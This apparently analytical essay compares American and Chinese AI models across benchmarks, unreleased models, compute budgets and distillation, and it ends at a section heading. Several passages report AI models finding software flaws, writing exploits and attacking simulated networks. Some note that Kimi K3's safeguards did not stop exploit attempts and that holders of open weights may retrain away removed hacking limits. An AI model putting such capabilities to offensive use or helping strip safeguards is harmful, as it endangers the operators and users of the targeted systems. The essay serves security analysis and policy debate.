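TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. The best open-weight models until then, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, were also Chinese and scored 32 points each. The release raised the best open-weight score from 32 to 46, but it did not improve what Chinese developers could build.

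Comparisons between the two countries usually set a Chinese open-weight model against an American closed one, and such a pair differs in two respects at once. Separating them takes four cells, here with scores on the new Artificial Analysis index:

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | No more than 32 in late October; Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 in November |
| Chinese | No more than 50 in late October | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |

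Two cells contain only upper limits. In the October ranking, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so no closed Chinese model can have scored above 50. The best open-weight models were the two Chinese models with 32, so no open-weight American model can have scored above 32. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from the American company Thinking Machines, on November 20, and it may not be the best of its kind.

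Among closed models, the United States leads by at least 15 points, unless a Chinese developer has released something much better since October. Among open-weight models, China leads by about 14 points or more, with the same reservation about new American releases. Because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, a study of "open versus closed" models will mostly measure the gap between the two countries, even if it never mentions either. The UK institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking is an example.

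Publishing a model's weights does not itself make the model worse, since K3.1 Pro was equally capable before and after Moonshot published its weights. Instead, a company's competitive position may affect whether it publishes them. A company with the best model can charge for access and would lose income by giving the weights away, while one in third place can use free weights to win users who would otherwise ignore it. If a Chinese developer took a clear lead, it might well stop publishing its weights, and the two columns would look very different.

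Safeguards also affect the scores. When Fable 5 refuses a request because of Anthropic's usage policy, the request goes automatically to the weaker Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 this way, and Moonshot's table marks the model's results as "with fallback". These scores reflect the answers customers would get, but where refusals were common, they are too low as a measure of what Anthropic can build. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem by testing the American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

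### Models that outsiders cannot test

K3 came third among models that the public could use. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, noted that the rankings left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released publicly. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it on April 7. scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the same version as the one announced.

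Delays of this kind affect a lag in a simple way. If an American model and the Chinese model that matches it both spent time inside their companies before release, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay.

Suppose Moonshot released K3 5.3 months after the American model it matched. If the American developer had held its finished model for six weeks (1.4 months) before release, and Moonshot had held K3 for two weeks (0.5 months), then K3 would have been finished 6.2 months after the American model. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American developers could add about a month to the usual estimates of the gap.

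K3 was far below Mythos, so counting Mythos would not change K3's backward-looking lag. It would increase the capability difference, which is the gap that would matter if the American government or the developer used the hidden model.

Governments can also change the gap between publicly available models. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

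The rankings changed immediately. On June 16 Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 60 points but "currently unavailable", which left Opus 4.8, with 56, as the best available model. The best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, had 44. Washington had cut the public gap from 16 points to 12 without changing what either country's developers could do. If Moonshot had finished K3 a month earlier, its 57 points would have topped the available models, and the headlines about a lost American lead would presumably have been even bolder.

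Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, had argued at a Beijing conference in January that the gap might be widening because "the US has many models that they have not released to ...". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports the remark, along with estimates by several researchers there that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Tang's opinion carries some weight because a co-founder of a Chinese AI company has little to gain from telling customers that its rivals are further ahead than they seem. But unreleased models only show that the gap is larger than it looks. For it to be widening, American companies would have to be holding back more than they used to, relative to Chinese ones, and Tang offered no measurement of that.

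scaling01 made a similar argument in July that allowed a partial test. The blogger suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had finished Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty, and predicted that if they were released nobody would talk about China catching up. By late October both were out. On the old index K3.1 Pro beat them by 2 points, and people went on talking about China catching up. On the new index GPT-6 Astra beat K3.1 Pro by 11. So the test did not settle the matter, because its result depended on which index one trusted.

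Chinese companies also have unreleased models. Moonshot said that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimizing the low-level programs that run on AI chips during the last stages of K3's development. Moonshot therefore used it internally for some weeks or months before the launch. Moonshot also limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so the public version may be weaker at them than what the company could have released. How much Chinese developers hold back is unknown.

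There are reasons to expect Chinese developers to hold back less than American companies do. Companies that are behind need attention and customers, and a secret model brings neither. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the same conference that serving customers already took up the vast majority of Chinese developers' compute, which leaves little for running a large secret model. But these arguments rest on incentives, which would change if the Chinese government began to treat the best models as military assets.

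### Using a model and being able to make one

Open-weight models give everyone the same access. An American bank that must keep its data on its own machines cannot install Claude Fable 5.2 there, so the strongest model compared here that it could run is K3.1 Pro. A bank in Shanghai would face the same choice. There is no gap in access between the two banks, even though a Chinese company developed the model and no American company has released an open-weight equivalent.

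Although K3's weights are open, most small organizations can't run it themselves, because Moonshot recommends using at least 64 linked AI chips. They can instead rent it from one of the 11 companies listed in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*. The license allows commercial use, with restrictions. Anyone with enough chips can run as many copies as they like, so a powerful Chinese open-weight model may most benefit the country with the most chips.

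This is why a Chinese lead in open-weight models is a more direct concern for American AI companies than for the American economy as a whole. When a business replaces Claude with K3.1 Pro, it saves money, but Anthropic loses a customer. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, argued that American AI executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models if they did not see them as serious competition.

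Chow listed three questions that K3 raised in Washington: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get the rest of the world to adopt American AI. For the second question, the gap in access matters more than the gap in invention. A ban would create a gap in access where none existed, because law-abiding American users would lose a capable model that everyone else could still use. Supporters of a ban would have to show that the risks of relying on Chinese models, or the harm to American developers, outweigh that loss.

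Attackers also benefit from equal access. The public versions of the American models that beat K3 at hacking have safeguards that block much of this work. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. Moonshot put limits on K3.1 Pro in response to this danger, but people who hold the weights can retrain a model and may be able to restore some of what the company removed.

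Published weights can't be withdrawn. The Commerce Department made Fable 5 unavailable within days, while K3 will remain in use whatever Moonshot or either government decides. But access to a model doesn't give a company the ability to make the next one. An American company that builds its products on K3.1 Pro has the weights but not Moonshot's training data, engineers or training systems. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, the American company could keep using K3.1 Pro while its Chinese competitors moved to the new model, and the gap in invention would become a gap in access as well.

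## Claude Mythos Preview: what a constant lag means when progress is exponential

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks that the company gave it to selected defenders first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The company expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so the project was a plan to use a temporary lead.

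### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is an attack that uses the flaw. Earlier models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment.

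Claude Mythos Preview was given a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked to find an unknown vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

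Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but this total is partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

AISI's independent evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reports that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of these challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of the model later finished in six of ten. As with Kimi K3, these results provide little evidence about how the model would perform against well-defended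 companies.

### When other models caught up

OpenAI matched part of this within weeks. GPT-5.5, also released in April, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview.

When Chinese models caught up depends on the task. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, and Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at detecting vulnerabilities, which would be a lag of about two months. But detection was the easier part of the job, and both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fell short of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. In October the security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was Irregular's best result yet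 for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders.

The clearest match came from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on October 23. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, and Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* describes it as modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. K3.1 Pro had therefore probably reached Mythos Preview's level in attacks on such networks about six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It did so even though Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

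### A constant lag when capability doubles

The same lag in months can be a small disadvantage or a large one, depending on how fast models improve. One common way to measure that speed is to track models' time horizons. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research nonprofit, estimates how long human experts need for each task in a set, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

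In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's results since late 2024 imply a faster doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. AISI calculated these figures for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. For its own hacking tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend.

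These estimates are rough. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

Suppose capability doubles every d months, and the follower reaches each level L months after the leader. If the leader starts at A, then after t months

leader = A × 2^(t/d)

follower = A × 2^((t − L)/d).

Dividing the first by the second gives

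ratio = 2^(L/d).

Time has dropped out, so the ratio stays constant as long as L and d do. Subtracting instead gives

difference = A × 2^(t/d) × (1 − 2^(−L/d)),

which doubles every d months, just as capability does.

If time horizons double every four months and the follower lags by eight months, the leader's time horizon is 2^(8/4) = 4 times the follower's. If the leader's is 16 hours, the follower's is 4 hours. A year later both have doubled three times, to 128 and 32 hours. The lag is still eight months and the ratio is still 4, but the difference has grown from 12 hours to 96.

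If capability doubled every two months, perhaps because AI was speeding up AI research, an eight-month lag would mean a ratio of 2^(8/2) = 16. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, the ratio would be only 2.2.

CAISI and Epoch AI use scales on which equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal factors. Exponential growth in time horizons appears on these scales as a roughly straight line, and a constant lag appears as a constant difference in points.

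### Ratios, differences and thresholds

A ratio is useful for comparing two models on the same job. Suppose a company divides a 128-hour project into pieces that match its model's time horizon and has an employee check each piece. The project requires 8 checks with the leader's model and 32 with the follower's. A year later, it requires 1 and 4. The follower's customers still do four times as much checking, but that now means 3 extra checks instead of 24, even though the difference in time horizons has grown eightfold.

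The difference in hours matters more for work that cannot be divided in this way. At the start of the example, only the leader's model has a good chance of completing tasks that take 4 to 16 hours. A year later, the range is 32 to 128 hours. The value of this advantage depends on how many valuable tasks fall within the range, which the time horizon does not measure.

The lag itself is the most useful number for a threshold. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the example, the leader's time horizon passes 20 hours after 1.3 months and the follower's after 9.3 months, so for eight months only the leader has a better-than-even chance on such tasks. If both time horizons doubled every two months instead, the leader would still have eight months to use each new ability before the follower gained it. But its time horizon would double four times in that period instead of twice,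 so it would have more new abilities to deal with at once.

### What defenders can do before others catch up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used this time to fix flaws. A scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in version 148. Mythos then identified 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Mozilla believes such models will shift the advantage toward defenders. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in April, an attacker using a Chinese model that reaches the same skill in October can no longer exploit it against anyone who has updated the browser.

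Finding flaws is faster than fixing them, though. Human experts have to confirm each one, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, between reporting a flaw to the maintainers and publishing the details. AISI put the lag of open-weight models in hacking at four to seven months, so at the short end, attackers could have a comparable model before the deadline passed.

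A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting "patch gap", the period when a flaw is public but many machines still have it. An organization that installs updates once a year gains little from a six-month window and may be worse off once the fixes are public.

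When an open-weight model crosses a threshold, it may also be much cheaper to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. At the lower price, an attacker can try many more targets.

In December AISI concluded that the lag in hacking had "broadly held" since July, while openly available models had become more skilled. In July the best model an attacker could download was comparable to Opus 4.6 or, on longer attacks, Opus 4.5. By December an attacker could download one comparable to Mythos 5. A defender who looked only at the lag would have missed this increase.

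An American lead of this kind leaves China exposed while it lasts. None of the named launch partners in Project Glasswing is Chinese. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, noted that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chinese users benefit when an American company fixes a flaw in widely used software such as Linux or Firefox, but software that only Chinese organizations use gets no such help.

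### How long until a Chinese model matches Mythos

In July scaling01 estimated when Chinese developers would reach Mythos Preview's general ability, as opposed to its skill at hacking. The model had no official score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the blogger derived one of 161, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 158 to 166. Kimi K3 had about 155.5. The blogger then extended three trend lines to see when each would reach 161:

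| Trend | Date | Months after April 7 | 90 percent interval, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| All leading Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | 11 | 8.7–14.4 |

The country-wide interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if Mythos Preview's score of 161 were exact. If the true score were 166, Moonshot would need about four more months to reach it at its rate of 13.8 points a year.

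These forward-looking lags are much longer than K3's backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because the American frontier had moved faster than the Chinese one. K3 was about as capable as GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 5.3 months older. The American frontier then took only 2 months to get from GPT-5.3-Codex to Mythos Preview. Moonshot would take 5.3 months to cover the same distance on its trend line, so the forward-looking lag is 5.3 − 2 + 5.3 = 8.6 months.

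A backward-looking lag can hide such a difference in speed for a long time. Suppose the follower is eight months behind and both sides double every four months. Then the leader starts doubling every two months, while the follower's pace stays the same. Eight months later, the follower reaches the level that the leader had when it sped up, so the backward-looking lag is still eight months. But the leader has doubled four times since then, so the ratio between them has grown from 4 to 16, and the follower will need 16 months to reach the leader's current level.

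Forecasts like these also have a weakness, because they assume that each developer will stay on its trend. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that Chinese developers reached Mythos Preview's level on simulated networks in about six and a half months, slightly below all three intervals. This does not refute the forecast, because those networks test only hacking and the index covers many subjects. But a defender who planned around the central estimate for general ability would have expected at least two more months to prepare than they had.

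### When followers converge

Unlike time horizons, which can grow without limit, success rates cannot exceed 100 percent. The gap in success rates between leader and follower therefore eventually closes, even if the follower always reaches each level of capability later.

The curve that METR fits to its tasks can be used to show this. According to METR's results, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about five times the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. This gives approximately

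chance of success = σ(0.6 × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in CAISI's formula. The table applies it to an eight-hour task, with the four-month doubling time and eight-month lag from before:

| Date | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Difference | Difference in success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 3 points |
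| One year earlier | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 15 points |
| Start | 16 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 29 points |
| One year later | 128 hours | 32 hours | 96 hours | 15 points |
| Two years later | 1,024 hours | 256 hours | 768 hours | 3 points |

The gap in success rates on a task widens while the task is too hard for both models, peaks when it is moderately difficult, and shrinks once both can usually do it. Even with a constant lag and a constant ratio between the models' time horizons, an analyst who tested only eight-hour tasks would report that the follower was catching up during the last two years, while one who measured the difference in time horizons would report that it had grown 64-fold.

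Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out the general conditions for this. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending on training compute grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If a is the yearly growth factor of the second developer's effective compute and b is the larger factor of the first's, then after t years the gap on a performance measure P is

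P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀),

where C₀ is the effective compute that both start with. The authors prove that this gap shrinks to zero whenever P has an upper limit. If P has no limit and grows in a regular way, the gap shrinks to zero only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extraordinarily slow. Raising compute from 10^10 to 10^100 operations moves a double logarithm (in base 10) only from 1 to 2.

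The result for bounded measures is strong because it holds even though the follower in this model falls further and further behind in time. At the model's growth rates, the fixed-budget developer takes ten years to get as far as the frontier developer gets in five and a half, yet the two end up with the same scores on any fixed test. Chinese developers also increase their spending, so they should converge with the frontier on such tests sooner. Convergence could still take many years, and the gap normally widens first.

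The same skill can often be measured on both a bounded and an unbounded scale. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, and that errors are independent. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, but the first model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and the second 693. Someone who checks every step will barely notice the difference, but without supervision the second model can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability.

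Which of the two matters depends on the purpose, as chess programs show. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But the stronger program still wins in a match against the phone. In cybersecurity, reproducing a known software flaw is like playing the champion, since the task is fixed and a good enough model can do it. Breaking into a network while a defender's AI tries to stop it is more like a match between programs, where the better one may keep its advantage however good both become.

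Fogelson and colleagues conclude from this that using export controls to limit China's compute only delays when Chinese models gain the capability that worries Washington, if that capability is bounded and Chinese chips and algorithms keep improving. If the capability is unbounded, the controls can keep the gap open.

Followers can also seem to catch up because a test is too easy, as on the mathematics contests that CAISI gave DeepSeek V4. The longest of AISI's short hacking challenges would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of those that would take an expert eight hours or more every time, so AISI has been building harder tests.

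### Whether a lead in software is too brief to matter

The history of Mythos Preview supports the objection that no lead in software lasts long. OpenAI matched the model on one important test within a month, and a Chinese company probably matched it on other tests within seven months. Followers know the goal is reachable, can read much of the leader's research, and can sometimes train on the outputs of its models. A strategy that depends on only one country having a particular ability for years is therefore unlikely to work.

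But a short lead can have lasting effects if its holder uses it in time. The flaws that Mozilla fixed will stay fixed, and an intruder who gets into a rival's network during that lead may stay there after the rival has an equally good model. A leader that is always eight months ahead also gains new advantages as it loses old ones. The objection is strongest if the new advantages matter less and less, and weakest if each doubling enables attacks that existing defenses cannot stop.

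Epoch AI notes that skeptics of the alarm about Mythos also point out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and launched without a cyber catastrophe following. This is some evidence that success on undefended test networks does not translate directly into damage. However, the safeguards on the public American models may partly explain why no catastrophe followed, and attackers had been able to run K3.1 Pro on their own machines for only about a month when AISI reported its results.

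## DeepSeek and the tenfold compute gap: why the models are only months apart

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Its figure for o1 is ten times as high, at 4 × 10^25, but this is a guess. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training for reasoning took little compute.

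DeepSeek's parent company said training cost only $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covered the final training run of V3, the base model behind R1, and left out earlier experiments.

The puzzle persisted after R1. In November 2026 Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the American lead in models at six to nine months and the American advantage in compute at roughly seven to one. Even a compute advantage of seven or ten to one can correspond to a lead of only a few months, and the size of the advantage depends on what one compares.

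### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI compared the largest training runs inside and outside China up to January 2025. Training compute had been growing 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At China's growth rate, Chinese runs would have needed about two years to reach the size foreign runs had already reached, which implies that the foreign runs used about eight times as much compute (2.9² ≈ 8.4). By April 2026 the gap in training compute had grown further, though not dramatically.

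Companies' budgets differ by more than their training runs do. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They compared these with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Final training runs |
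|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute but only about 15 times as much on final training runs. The two companies' figures cover different periods, and the shares spent on final runs are rough estimates. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

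MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups, but China also has giants such as Alibaba. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The two figures are compatible because most compute is not used by the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

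### One training run needs only part of a country's compute

In a RAND commentary on America's compute advantage, Lennart Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and has less room to try out new products. Similarly, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute can set aside enough for a large training run, since even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

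A large Chinese company could afford a set of training runs as expensive as OpenAI's in 2024 if it could get the chips. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. Such runs would cost about 3 percent of one year's investment. The comparison is loose because Alibaba's figure is for equipment that lasts for years, while OpenAI's is for computing time.

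Heim's argument explains how a Chinese developer could find the compute for a run as large as o1's, but not how DeepSeek came close to o1 with a tenth of the operations. The argument also weakens as training runs grow, because a country can easily spare a few percent of its chips for one project, but sparing half of them would mean giving up much of its other AI use. Heim notes that developers went from training on two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and he expects export controls to have more effect if this growth continues.

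### Turning a compute ratio into a lag

Ability, as measured by indexes like the ECI, rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute:

ability = k × log(effective compute).

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower always has 1/r as much. The follower then trails by a constant k × log(r) points. The earlier formula for converting a ratio into a lag gives a delay of log(r) ÷ log(g) years.

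The lag would be constant as long as more effective compute always meant more ability. The difference in points would also be constant only if ability followed the logarithm of effective compute.

The growth rate g is growth in compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It also estimates that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. That puts g at 12 for Anthropic and 9 for OpenAI. The older figure of 4.8-fold annual growth in training compute would give 14.4.

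| Basis for the growth rate | Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from a tenfold deficit | Lag if the follower is three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending | 9-fold | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Anthropic's spending | 12-fold | 11.1 months | 5.8 months |
| Training runs outside China, to January 2025 | 14.4-fold | 10.4 months | 5.4 months |

A tenfold deficit is therefore worth about a year, and a threefold advantage in efficiency cuts that roughly in half.

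The first two rows treat spending as if it were compute. A dollar usually buys more computing each year, so the true growth rates are probably higher and the lags shorter. The table also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If American training compute grew 4.8-fold a year and Chinese training compute 2.9-fold, with equal gains in efficiency, a tenfold ratio would become 27-fold after two years, and the lag would rise from 10 months to 15. The last column holds only if the leader does not adopt the follower's methods.

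The formula can also be used to calculate how efficient a developer with less compute must be to stay within a given lag. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the eight-month lag CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 corresponds to a 5.2-fold difference in effective compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to be only 1.9 times as efficient to stay that close. Epoch AI's seven-month average lag would require it to be 2.3 times as efficient, and a four-month lag would require 4.4 times. Four months is the interval between the o1 preview and R1, and also Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models since January 2026.

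So the efficiency advantage that needs explaining is about two- to fourfold, much less than tenfold. Even that may be too high if Parrack's 3.5-to-one ratio is right for the companies that build the best models, because that ratio produces a six-month lag with no difference in efficiency.

### What followers learn from leaders

A follower can save compute by using what others have discovered. After OpenAI announced o1, other developers knew that reasoning models worked and could concentrate on building them. Several built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

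Epoch AI gives another example from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics, who knew only the broad outline of its design, built a similar program called RoseTTAFold within seven months. With roughly half the compute, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

OpenAI spent about $10 on R&D compute for every dollar that went into final training runs. Much of the rest went to finding out which ideas worked, so a follower who already knew could in principle avoid most of that cost.

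If spillovers let followers run fewer experiments, followers would devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax spent only about $4.40 on R&D compute for every dollar of final runs, but Z.ai spent about $8, which is closer to OpenAI's ratio. Excluding the final runs of MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers its final-run share to about 12 percent, although that figure is too low because the total still includes Hailuo experiments. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but both Chinese companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, so spillovers had not made experiments unnecessary.

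Spillovers also help leaders. DeepSeek published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs when it runs, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. American developers can use both. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which could take about three months.

### Distillation

Distillation favors followers more than spillovers do, because a company at the frontier has no stronger rival to learn from. Strictly speaking, distillation trains a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model see only its finished text, so they train on that instead.

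DeepSeek showed how well this can work. It used about 800,000 examples from R1, some 4 billion tokens, to train smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. These are the scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a science test (GPQA Diamond):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
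| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost more than half of it on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. This difference suggests that relying on a single benchmark can greatly overstate the reduction.

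The gains from distillation appear smaller on broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open-weight model, outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Still, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

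Epoch AI concludes that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective, but probably not ten times. A gain of that size would be enough to explain lags of four to eight months. The evidence is weak, though, because some of the figures count tokens and others count parameters, and neither translates directly into compute.

Distillation also can't easily replace a developer's own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. And distillation works only on models the follower can use, so American companies can protect an advantage by keeping a model private.

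The alleged copying is extensive. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek needed to distill R1. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

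Chinese documents also suggest that the method is widely used. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other records and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. But the amount of copying does not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it.

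### The measures of 2026

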